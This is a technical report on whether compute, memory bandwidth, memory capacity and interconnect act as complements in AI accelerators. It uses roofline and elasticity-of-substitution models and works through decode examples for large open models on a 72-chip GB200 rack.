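# Are Compute, Memory and Interconnect Complements in AI Hardware, and Does the Slowest-Improving One Set the Pace?

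## What are the hardware inputs to AI, and what would make them complements?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best-known examples. By late 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

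People usually rate such a chip by its arithmetic speed, but the numbers it works on sit in memory, which is limited in both size and speed. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so several chips share the work and exchange results over links. The four hardware inputs are therefore arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect. *LIMINAL* (2025), a mathematical model of how fast hardware can generate text, describes a machine by the same four and measures interconnect by the delay in synchronising chips.

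These inputs improve at different speeds. If one can replace another, economists call them substitutes, and uneven progress matters little because engineers can use more of whichever improves fastest. If they can't replace each other, they are complements, and the fast-improving inputs end up partly idle while the slow one limits the whole machine. Economists use a number to measure how easily one input can replace another.

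### One token through a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which the hardware multiplies by other numbers that represent the text. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast this model could run on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and the specifications it uses are enough to follow a single token through the hardware.

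The weights must first fit in memory. At half a byte each, they take up 500 GB. **Memory capacity** is the number of bytes that fit in a chip's main memory, which in most AI accelerators is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The rack has 13.4 TB of it, about 186 GB per chip, so the model needs at least three chips to run. It would need seven of the older Nvidia H100, which has 80 GB according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, SemiAnalysis' catalogue of chip specifications and benchmarks.

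Next, the weights have to reach the arithmetic units. **Memory bandwidth** is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its main memory and those units. The rack's total is 576 TB per second. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 32 billion. Those weights take up 16 GB, and moving them takes about 28 microseconds.

Each of those weights then takes part in one multiplication and one addition. **FLOP/s** is the number of such operations a chip can perform per second at a stated number precision, and "peak" FLOP/s is the maximum on the datasheet. For 4-bit numbers the rack's peak is 720 quadrillion per second. The 64 billion operations for our token would take about 0.09 microseconds, so moving the weights takes some 300 times as long as multiplying them. (The sum leaves out attention, the step that relates a token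 to the text before it.)

Each chip holds only some of the weights, so it computes only part of the result, and the chips have to exchange these parts many times per token. **Interconnect** means the links between chips, described by their bandwidth, their latency (the delay before a message arrives) and the number of chips they join. The chips that share the fastest links form the scale-up domain, which has 72 chips in this rack and eight in many servers. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson of Google, 2026) argues that latency matters more than link bandwidth when a model generates text, because the messages are small and frequent.

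Processing a single token for a single user is the worst case for memory, and almost nobody runs an expensive machine that way. In **training**, developers pass enormous amounts of text through a model, many tokens in parallel, and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. Inference, which is running the finished model, has two phases. **Prefill** processes the whole input at once, so one read of the weights serves thousands of tokens. **Decode** writes the output one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each.

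During prefill the machine also stores intermediate results for each token of context, to avoid recomputing them later. This store is called the **KV cache** (for "keys and values"), and decode rereads it for every new token. In Epoch AI's example, the cache takes up about 280 MB for a user with 8,000 tokens of input. A **batch** is the set of requests or examples that the machine processes together. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a short guide from the Belgian research centre imec, points out that one read of the weights serves the whole batch, but each user has a separate KV cache. Batching therefore reduces the amount of weight data read per user, but not the amount of cache data.

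Workloads vary a good deal in how heavily they depend on each input. Ma and Patterson list the main bottlenecks for seven kinds of inference, from ordinary decode to long-context and multimodal models. They list memory bandwidth for six, memory capacity for five, and arithmetic only for diffusion models, which produce all their tokens in one step and then refine them.

### Measuring substitution

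A production function gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the output might be tokens per second and the inputs FLOP/s and memory bandwidth. The **binding input** is the only one whose increase would raise output now.

Epoch AI's exercise shows that the binding input can change with the number of users, even on the same hardware. It assumes that a job takes as long as the slower of the arithmetic and the data movement. For a batch of B users, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds and the data movement about 869 + 0.5 × B. The 869 milliseconds is the time needed to read all the weights a thousand times, once per output token, and it doesn't depend on the number of users. The two times are equal at about 870 users. Faster memory would raise output only below that number, and more FLOP/s only above it.

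The binding input is a fact about one moment. For longer-run questions economists use the **elasticity of substitution**, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another at constant output. Suppose that memory bandwidth becomes 1% dearer relative to arithmetic. A buyer who minimises cost for the same output will then raise the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth by about σ percent. The usual formula that keeps σ the same everywhere is the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function:

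Y = (a·X₁^ρ + b·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the inputs, and a and b are weights that add up to 1. The parameter ρ can take any value up to 1, and three textbook production functions are special cases. Take a = b = ½ and one unit of each input, so that output is 1, and then increase X₁ alone:

| Case | ρ | σ | Formula | Output if X₁ doubles | Output if X₁ grows 100-fold |
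|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | infinite | a·X₁ + b·X₂ | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Cobb–Douglas | approaches 0 | 1 | X₁^a · X₂^b | 1.41 | 10 |
| An intermediate case | −1 | 0.5 | 1/(a/X₁ + b/X₂) | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| Leontief | approaches −∞ | 0 | min(X₁, X₂) | 1 | 1 |

The first three cases are hard to tell apart after one doubling, so it may be hard to infer which one applies from a single generation of chips. After a hundredfold increase, they differ widely. With σ = 0.5, output stays below 2 however large X₁ becomes, while under Cobb–Douglas it grows without limit as X₁ increases.

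This is why σ = 1 is the dividing line. Below it, a fixed amount of one input caps output, however much of the other is available. From here on, "complements" means inputs with σ below 1. (In everyday usage, inputs are also complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, which is true of bandwidth and arithmetic even under Cobb–Douglas.) But the cap can be very high. With σ = 0.9 and the same equal weights, output could still grow up to 512-fold with X₂ fixed. So unless σ is well below 1, knowing that two inputs are complements doesn't tell us much about when one will hold back output.

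A simple model of computing hardware suggests a low σ. Suppose a program needs W operations and Q bytes of memory traffic per token, and the machine supplies F operations and M bytes per second. The arithmetic takes W/F seconds and the traffic takes Q/M. If the two overlap perfectly, the machine produces min(F/W, M/Q) tokens per second, which is the Leontief function. The roofline model, a chart engineers use to see what limits a single chip, relies on the same reasoning. If the arithmetic and traffic don't overlap at all, their times add up and output is 1/(W/F + Q/M), the intermediate case in the table, with σ = 0.5. Epoch AI defends the perfect-overlap version by arguing that one of the two times is usually much longer than the other, and that the machine can load the next layer's weights while it computes the current one. The inputs are complements under either assumption, as long as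 W and Q stay fixed.

With four inputs, a single σ is a crude summary because the basic formula then makes every pair equally replaceable, which probably isn't true of hardware. More memory per chip lets a model fit on fewer chips, and Ma and Patterson note that messages make fewer hops between chips in a smaller system. Memory capacity can therefore replace some interconnect. Capacity itself seems harder to replace when a machine's total memory is too small for the model.

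### Chips, stocks and delivered capacity

Much confusion about lagging inputs comes from mixing up three quantities. One is the attributes of a single chip, as listed on its datasheet. Memory bandwidth has lagged by this measure. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

Another is the total stock of each attribute in the world. Epoch AI counts the stock of arithmetic in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million. This count excludes memory, and Epoch AI describes it as an imperfect proxy for real performance. Epoch AI similarly calculates total memory bandwidth by multiplying shipments of each chip by its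 bandwidth.

The order reverses for the world's total stock of hardware. In Epoch AI's inference exercise, total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and total arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold, which would make arithmetic the slower input. This doesn't contradict the comparison of individual chips, because the two cover different years and number formats. The stock also depends on which chips people buy, which datasheets don't show. Any claim about "the slowest-improving input" therefore has to specify whether it refers to individual chips or the total stock.

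Adding up the installed stock of each input makes the inputs look easier to recombine than they are. Manufacturers combine high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the processor in one package, and spare bandwidth on one chip can't feed idle arithmetic units on another in a different data centre.

Users care about **delivered capacity**, which is the useful output on a stated workload, such as tokens per second at a required speed per user. It can differ greatly on identical hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, as of late 2025, could together produce 20 billion output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the estimate falls by a factor of 40, to 500 million. Both estimates allow for imperfect hardware use. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to real benchmark runs and got 65% of peak arithmetic and 30%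 of peak bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure also includes the effect of time that chips spend communicating.

Measured capacity also depends on whether a buyer needs fast answers or cheap bulk text. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites benchmark results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack from the industry consortium MLCommons. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,928 tokens per second in total, but only 31.9 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 in total and 160.9 per user.

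*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, Epoch AI, 2026) introduces an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies gives two of its results, both for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps. A GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, with only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip with the same silicon in a group of eight. These are modelled figures for one family of workloads, and a different mix would give different ratios. But the estimated gain in capacity from H100 to GB300 is ten times the gain in FLOP/s, which rules out peak FLOP/s as a stand-in for delivered capacity on this kind of work.

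### The claim

Epoch AI argues in its inference exercise that whichever of arithmetic and memory bandwidth grows more slowly will eventually determine how fast inference capacity grows. This report extends the claim to memory capacity and interconnect, and tests whether the elasticities of substitution between the four inputs are below 1 for a stated workload at a stated speed per user. If they are, the growth rate of delivered capacity will tend in the long run towards that of the input whose total stock grows most slowly.

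The slowest-growing input may not be the one that limits output today. Suppose a machine has ten times as much arithmetic capacity as its memory can supply with data, and bandwidth doubles every year relative to arithmetic. Arithmetic will take more than three years to become the limit, and until then output will grow at the faster rate of bandwidth. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agentic capacity grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit arithmetic. This doesn't refute the claim that the slowest-improving input sets the pace, but it shows that the claim could be a poor guide over a year or two. Economists call the long-run version of the claim the Baumol effect, in which the slow-improving input also takes a growing share of cost.

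A more serious difficulty is that model designers can change W and Q. Kimi K2.6 uses a form of attention that stores a compressed KV cache, which, according to Epoch AI, requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic per token during decode but saves a great deal of memory traffic. Chip designers can also change the proportions of the hardware. Ma and Patterson list five HBM stacks on Nvidia's H100 and eight on the B100 that followed. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the requirements of these workloads conflict and that no single architecture dominates, so chip designers have to choose which requirements to favor.

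The answer may therefore depend on whether the software and hardware can change. A fixed program on a fixed chip has little room to substitute, so its σ should be close to zero. An industry that can rewrite its models and redesign its chips has more room, so its σ should be higher, but we can't tell from the arithmetic of a single token whether it is higher than 1.

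## Do arithmetic and memory bandwidth act as complements on a single chip?

For a fixed program, arithmetic and memory bandwidth are complements, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and ½. This follows from how a processor spends its time, and computer architects worked out most of the reasoning before AI chips existed.

### The memory wall

In the early 1990s processors were getting faster much more quickly than memory was. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, asked when the gap would start to hurt. Processors keep copies of data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. If a fraction p of memory accesses find their data there, the average access takes

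t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

where t_c is the access time of the cache and t_m that of main memory. Wulf and McKee assumed that 99% of accesses find their data in the cache and that main memory starts out four times slower. They let processors and caches speed up by 80% a year and memory by 7%. The average access then takes 1.5 processor cycles in 2000, 8.3 in 2005 and 99 in 2010. If one instruction in five uses memory, the program hits the "wall" once an access takes more than five cycles. From then on, a faster processor doesn't shorten the run at all.

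*Reflections on the memory wall* (McKee, 2004) revisits the note that coined the phrase and the controversy that followed. In *The Memory Wall Fallacy* (TU Wien), Anton Ertl argues that the note's flaw is its assumption of a fixed 1% cache miss rate. Even a perfect cache has to fetch each piece of data once, but the number of these fetches depends on how much memory a program uses and hardly at all on how many instructions it runs. A program that works for a long time on a little data may therefore never hit the memory wall, though Ertl accepts that others will.

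The objection is sound. Whether memory holds a program back depends on both hardware trends and how much arithmetic the program does per byte it fetches. Generating text with a language model does little arithmetic per byte, because the weights don't fit in the chip's cache and must be fetched from memory repeatedly.

Wulf and McKee wrote mainly about memory latency, whereas the AI literature is mostly about bandwidth. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared the two over about 20 years of processors, memory, networks and disks. In the time that bandwidth doubled, latency improved by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. Memory bandwidth also lagged processor throughput, rising 120-fold over the period while throughput rose 2,250-fold. Some authors now use "memory wall" to cover capacity, bandwidth and latency, as Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024)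 do in *AI and Memory Wall*.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple formula for the fastest a program can run on a given chip:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

**Arithmetic intensity** is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from main memory. (Williams and colleagues call it "operational intensity" because they count only the traffic that gets past the caches.) A plot of the limit on a program's speed against its intensity slopes up and then runs flat, like a roof. It flattens at the chip's **machine balance**, which is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. Bandwidth limits programs with intensity below that point, and arithmetic limits those above it.

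AMD's four-core Opteron X4 used the same socket as the two-core X2, so it had the same peak memory bandwidth, but slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed. The machine balance rose from about 1 operation per byte to 4.4. According to the roofline model, a program with an intensity below 1 gains nothing from upgrading to the X4, one with an intensity of 2 can run about twice as fast, and only programs above 4.4 get the full benefit.

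Williams and colleagues also ran four scientific programs on four machines, and all 16 results stayed within the limits they had calculated. The most lopsided program multiplies a matrix consisting mostly of zeros by a vector, and performs only 0.25 operations per byte:

| Machine | Peak arithmetic (GFLOP/s) | Best measured bandwidth (GB/s) | Roofline limit (GFLOP/s) | Achieved (GFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
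| Intel Xeon | 75 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| AMD Opteron X4 | 74 | 17.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Sun UltraSPARC T2+ | 19 | 36.7 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| IBM Cell | 29 | 47.6 | 11.9 | 11.8 |

The Sun machine had a quarter of the Xeon's peak arithmetic but ran the program 2.6 times as fast. The machines differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bandwidth. Still, peak arithmetic would have been a very poor guide to choosing between them for this job.

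### From one request to a full batch

For the H100, Nvidia lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. The speed assumes "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in suitably prepared weights. Nvidia (2024) notes on an early datasheet that the speed is half as high without sparsity. That is about 989 trillion operations per second, which gives a machine balance of about 295 operations per byte.

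Suppose this chip runs a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, all of which are used for every token. The weights take up 16 GB, so reading them takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The 16 billion operations for one token take about 0.016 milliseconds. The intensity is 1 operation per byte, and the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time.

One read of the weights serves the whole batch, so a batch of B requests has an intensity of B operations per byte, and the two times meet at about 295 requests:

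| Requests in batch | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens/s, perfect overlap | Tokens/s, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.78 | 0.016 | 209 | 209 |
| 32 | 4.78 | 0.52 | 6,700 | 6,045 |
| 295 | 4.78 | 4.77 | 61,800 | 30,900 |
| 590 | 4.78 | 9.55 | 61,800 | 41,200 |

If arithmetic and memory transfers overlap perfectly, the chip can serve up to 295 requests at once and still give each user 209 tokens per second. At 590 requests, total throughput is no higher than at 295, so each user gets half as many tokens per second.

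This calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the KV caches. They add to memory traffic and take up capacity, so a real chip may run out of memory before it reaches the balance point.

Gholami and colleagues measured the effect of low intensity by running two language models of similar size on an Intel server processor, one request at a time. BERT-Base processes all its tokens at once, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. They needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

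The balance of newer chips depends heavily on the number format. Nvidia lists three speeds without sparsity for Rubin, its newest data-centre chip, alongside a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. The table compares them with the H100 and with one GB200 chip, using Epoch AI's figures for the 72-chip rack:

| Chip and format | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Balance (operations/byte) | Requests needed to reach it |
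|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | 295 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 10,000 | 8.0 | 1,250 | 313 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 208 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | 456 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,823 | 456 |

The last column applies to the same kind of model, again without the KV cache, but allows for smaller weights taking fewer bytes to move. A 4-bit weight needs two operations and occupies half a byte, so each request contributes 4 operations per byte, compared with 1 for 16-bit weights. By this measure, Rubin has more arithmetic relative to its bandwidth than the H100 when both run at 8 bits, and less when both run at 16 bits. From the H100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits, the batch needed to keep the arithmetic units busy grew only about 1.5-fold, although the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth grew sixfold.

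Nvidia lowered Rubin's specified memory bandwidth during 2026. Its preliminary datasheet from June gave the same arithmetic speeds as the later specifications but a bandwidth of 22 TB/s. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported the reduction in October. The lower bandwidth raised the 4-bit balance from about 1,590 to 1,823 operations per byte. If the roofline is right, work below 1,590 operations per byte loses 13% of its top speed, while work above 1,823 loses nothing.

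### Deriving the elasticity

To see why σ is 0 with perfect overlap and ½ with none, suppose a buyer wants one token every T seconds at the lowest cost. As before, each token needs W operations and Q bytes of traffic, and the machine supplies F operations per second and M bytes per second. A unit of F costs r_F, and a unit of M costs r_M.

If the chip moves data and computes one after the other, then T = W/F + Q/M. A little more arithmetic speed saves W/F² seconds per unit, and a little more bandwidth saves Q/M². The buyer has found the cheapest machine when a dollar saves the same amount of time on either input, which gives

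M/F = √(Q/W) × √(r_F/r_M)

Because of the square root, a 1% change in relative prices changes the ratio of the inputs by only 0.5%, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is ½.

If arithmetic and memory transfers overlap perfectly, the runtime T is the larger of the arithmetic time W/F and the transfer time Q/M. Shortening the smaller of the two doesn't reduce T, so the buyer always chooses M/F = Q/W, whatever the prices of arithmetic and bandwidth. The elasticity of substitution σ is therefore 0.

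Real chips partly overlap arithmetic and data movement. A convenient formula for this is T = ((W/F)^p + (Q/M)^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 means no overlap and a very large p means perfect overlap. It is a CES function with σ = 1/(1 + p), so p = 2 gives σ = ⅓.

The degree of overlap matters much less when one input is far scarcer than the other. In the H100 example, overlap changes output by a factor of two at 295 requests, but by only 0.3% at one request. In both cases, faster arithmetic can't give a single user more than 209 tokens per second without faster memory.

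### Programs with many steps

A real program has many steps with different intensities. Suppose that the chip overlaps arithmetic and data movement within each step but runs the steps in sequence. Total time is then the sum of the slower time in each step. If arithmetic-limited steps take up a share s of the total, 1% faster arithmetic saves about s percent of the time. Making arithmetic k times as fast gives

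speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The gain from faster arithmetic follows **Amdahl's law**, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show that the serial part of a program limits the gain from parallel computing. If a request spends 40% of its time on prefill, limited by arithmetic, and 60% on decode, limited by bandwidth, doubling arithmetic speed makes the whole request 1.25 times as fast. Infinitely fast arithmetic would make it only 1.67 times as fast. The real gain may be smaller, because some prefill steps will become limited by bandwidth as arithmetic speeds up.

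A varied program leaves more room for substitution than a single step with perfect overlap, because some step always benefits from more of either input, but σ still can't exceed ½. The buyer's condition keeps the same form, except that Q now counts only the traffic of the bandwidth-limited steps and W only the operations of the arithmetic-limited ones. As the buyer shifts towards bandwidth, some steps stop being limited by it. Q then falls and W rises, so further bandwidth becomes less attractive and the buyer responds less to prices.

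### Comparing the formulas with measured run times

Benchmark results give some evidence of where real machines fall in this range. McCalpin (2003), in *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC*, modeled 939 published results from SPECfp_rate2000, a standard set of scientific programs. The model assumes that arithmetic and memory access don't overlap, so it adds the time for each, and it lets memory traffic per operation depend on cache size. It estimated the scores to within about 16%, but McCalpin chose its four parameters to fit these same results, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

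McCalpin also argued that a performance measure has to add up times, because any other way of combining speeds lacks diminishing returns. This goes too far, since Cobb–Douglas has diminishing returns too. But Cobb–Douglas lacks the ceiling on output that any program with a fixed number of bytes to move must have.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Non-Overlapping, Sensitivity-Based Performance Models* (The University of Texas at Austin, 2020), a keynote from 2016, describes a cleaner test, in which McCalpin changed a machine's processor and memory frequencies separately and timed the same programs at each setting. A weather simulation took between about 120 and 210 seconds, depending on the setting. The sum of arithmetic time, memory time and a small constant for reading and writing files tracked those times closely, with a slope within 1% of the ideal. Across the programs in the talk, formulas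 that assumed no overlap between arithmetic and memory time fitted better than formulas that assumed overlap.

These results point to a σ near ½ for general-purpose processors running scientific code. For AI chips, σ is probably closer to 0, since they can load weights ahead of time, as Epoch AI argues. But the claim that the slowest input sets the pace depends less on whether σ is 0 or ½ than on σ being well below 1.

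### What the roofline leaves out

Chips rarely reach the speeds on their datasheets. Williams and colleagues account for this with lower "ceilings" under the roof, one for each optimisation that a program lacks. For the Opteron X2, bandwidth falls from 15 GB/s to 11 GB/s without software prefetching (requesting data before the program needs it), and to 4.8 GB/s if the program also leaves data in memory attached to the other processor. Such losses move the balance point. If an H100 reached only 65% of its peak arithmetic speed and 30% of its peak bandwidth, the shares Epoch AI got from benchmark runs, our 8-billion-weight model would need about 640 requests to reach balance instead of 295.

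The roofline model accounts for latency only indirectly. To use its full memory bandwidth, a chip must have enough requests under way at once that the data in transit equals bandwidth times latency. Patterson's figures for memory modules imply that this amount rose from about 3 bytes in 1980 to 83 in 2000, because bandwidth grew much faster than latency fell. A program that can't issue enough requests in parallel will fall short of both the bandwidth and arithmetic limits.

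Memory capacity can also limit a chip's performance. Zhao and Liu (2026) point out in *Heterogeneous Computing* that chips serving language models often leave both their arithmetic and their bandwidth underused, which they attribute to a lack of memory capacity. The basic roofline model can't represent this because it doesn't include capacity.

The links between chips are missing too. Zhao and Liu consider them the next bottleneck in inference after memory, and expect larger models spread over more chips to reach it soon. McCalpin's formula can include them by adding a third time, and the result then depends heavily on message length. In an example with illustrative numbers, a cluster of small IBM servers is about twice as fast as one large server when messages are long, but only about 60% as fast when they are short.

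These derivations also hold W and Q fixed, but programmers can change both. Williams and colleagues raised the intensity of a fluid simulation from 0.70 to 1.07 operations per byte just by changing how it writes to memory. On a chip limited by bandwidth, that speeds up the simulation about as much as 50% more bandwidth would.

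## Which input limits a model when it generates text?

Any of the four inputs can limit decode, depending on how many requests a machine serves at once and how long their contexts are. On a 2026 rack running a large open model, communication delay between chips limits a single request, memory bandwidth limits a few hundred at once, and arithmetic limits many thousands of short ones. With thousands of very long requests, memory bandwidth and capacity limit output together.

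### The time for one step

In each decode step, the machine writes one token for every request in the batch. A short formula gives the time this takes:

T = max(B·W/F, (V + B·K)/M) + D

As before, W is the number of operations per token, F the machine's operations per second and M its memory bandwidth. B is the number of requests, V the bytes of weights the machine reads in the step, and K the bytes of KV cache it reads per request. D is the time chips spend waiting for each other's messages. Memory capacity limits B, because the weights and every request's cache have to fit in memory.

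*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the LIMINAL paper, and *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) both use a formula of this form. They let arithmetic and memory reads overlap but add the delay separately, because a chip needs the combined result of one stage before it can compute the next. Erdil notes that chips could load some weights into their on-chip caches while they wait, but leaves this out for simplicity.

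In a mixture-of-experts model, V depends on B. Such a model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Different requests need different experts, so the model has to read more weights for a larger batch. If it uses one expert in s for each token, selected evenly and independently of the other tokens, Erdil's formula for the share of experts it reads per batch is 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B.

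### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one rack

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail to calculate these numbers for the V4-Pro model. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token. Each of its 61 layers has 384 experts, of which each token uses six, and one additional expert that every token uses. SemiAnalysis' specifications page, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, lists the expert weights at 4 bits and most of the others at 8 bits, so the whole model takes up about 800 GB.

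V4-Pro also reads much less of its KV cache than it stores when the context is long. In 30 of its layers, it merges the entries for every four tokens into one, and a small search step called the indexer picks 1,024 merged entries to read in full. In the other 31 layers, it merges the entries for every 128 tokens and reads them all. It also keeps the 128 most recent tokens unmerged. These dimensions imply that a request with 8,000 tokens of context stores about 44 MB and reads 27 MB per step. At one million tokens, the longest context the model supports, it stores 4.9 GB and reads 0.64 GB. DeepSeek says the million-token cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a common older design. That works out to 5.0 GB, close to the 4.9 GB calculated here.

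This example uses the same rack as the Kimi K2.6 example, with 72 GB200 chips, 13.4 TB of memory and 576 TB/s of bandwidth. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so the relevant peak is the 8-bit rate of 360 quadrillion operations per second, half the 4-bit peak. This gives a machine balance of 625 operations per byte. If the main attention step runs at 16 bits, a token needs the equivalent of about 120 billion 8-bit operations at 8,000 tokens of context and 307 billion at a million.

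Davies and colleagues assume that each layer needs three synchronisations, each taking 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16 chips. Over 61 layers, the delay adds up to 0.27 milliseconds.

| Context (tokens) | Requests | Memory reads (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Delay (ms) | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.27 | 2,950 | 2,950 |
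| 8,000 | 256 | 1.37 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 610 | 155,000 |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 1.86 | 3.33 | 0.27 | 280 | 2.8 million |
| 8,000 | 286,000 (memory full) | 14.9 | 95.1 | 0.27 | 10 | 3.0 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.07 | 0.0009 | 0.27 | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| 1 million | 256 | 1.65 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 520 | 133,000 |
| 1 million | 2,550 (memory full) | 4.23 | 2.17 | 0.27 | 220 | 566,000 |

These are upper limits, since they assume peak speeds and work spread perfectly evenly over the chips.

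A single request spends about 80% of its time waiting for messages. Its token uses few experts, so the rack reads only 37 GB of weights per step, which 72 chips can do very quickly. Batching at first helps less than in the 8-billion-weight example, where one read of the weights served every request. With 64 requests, the rack has to read 64% of the experts, which brings the total to about 516 GB of weights. The arithmetic intensity rises from about 3 operations per byte to 15, less than a fivefold increase for 64 times as many requests.

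At 256 requests the rack reads nearly all the experts, so additional short requests add very little memory traffic. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 4,900 requests, long before memory is full. Ma and Patterson leave arithmetic out of their research agenda for decode because they consider it relatively easy to supply, and their judgment holds for this model up to several thousand short requests.

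At a million tokens of context, arithmetic never becomes the limit. Each extra request adds 307 billion operations and 0.64 GB of reads, or 478 operations per byte, which is below the machine balance of 625. Memory capacity limits the batch to about 2,550 requests. At that size the model performs only 321 operations per byte read, so the arithmetic units are busy for at most about half of each step. More memory capacity would allow a larger batch and keep them busier, but never fully busy, however much is added.

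### Doubling one input at a time

We can find the limiting input in each situation by improving one input and leaving the rest unchanged. The table gives the gain in total tokens per second. In the last row, the rack always serves as many requests as fit.

| Situation | Twice the arithmetic | Twice the bandwidth | Twice the capacity | Half the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 8,000 tokens | 0% | 10% | 0% | 68% |
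| 256 requests, 8,000 tokens | 0% | 71% | 0% | 9% |
| 10,000 requests, 8,000 tokens | 69% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2,550 requests, 1 million tokens | 0% | 84% | 23% | 3% |

Doubling an input that isn't the limiting one usually gains little or nothing, as with other complements. The delay is a partial exception because it adds to the step time rather than overlapping with the rest, so shortening it always helps a little. Its elasticity of substitution with the slower of bandwidth and arithmetic is ½, as in the no-overlap case for a single chip.

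On real machines, delay and bandwidth probably matter over a wider range of batch sizes than peak specifications suggest. Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5. Besides the efficiencies of 65% for arithmetic and 30% for bandwidth, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which covers communication latency, the scheduling of work on the chips, and uneven loads between experts. With these values, V4-Pro would generate about 190 tokens per second for a single user instead of 2,950. At 256 short requests, the fixed delay would still be slightly longer than the time spent on memory reads, and arithmetic would become the limit only at about 13,000 requests. These numbers are rough because the fit comes from Kimi K2.5, not V4-Pro.

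### Does capacity limit decode?

Erdil disagrees with Zhao and Liu about how much memory capacity matters. He argues that it rarely limits an efficient setup on Nvidia hardware. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its entire 80 GB. If its memory is full and it reads all of it at each step, it can't generate more than about 41 tokens per second per user. Anyone who wants faster output has to leave some memory empty, so adding more memory wouldn't help. The same argument applies to the GB200 rack, which needs 23 milliseconds to read all its memory.

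Zhao and Liu instead treat memory capacity as a separate limit and measure it by the "capacity footprint", the bytes of memory needed per request. They calculate the footprint for several kinds of AI agent running a dense model with 70 billion weights. Every exchange with its environment adds text to a coding agent's context, which can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes more than a million. Most of the agents need more memory per request than a single Nvidia B200 has. An operator then has to add chips just to hold the data, and the chips' arithmetic units sit mostly idle because the intensity stays low.

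The disagreement depends largely on whether the model reads everything it stores. If it does, filling the memory also means heavy traffic on the memory bus, and Erdil is right for anyone who wants more than about 40 tokens per second. But at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro reads only about an eighth of its cache per step, so the rack can fill its memory and still generate 220 tokens per second for each user. Methods that reduce reads more than storage therefore make memory capacity more important.

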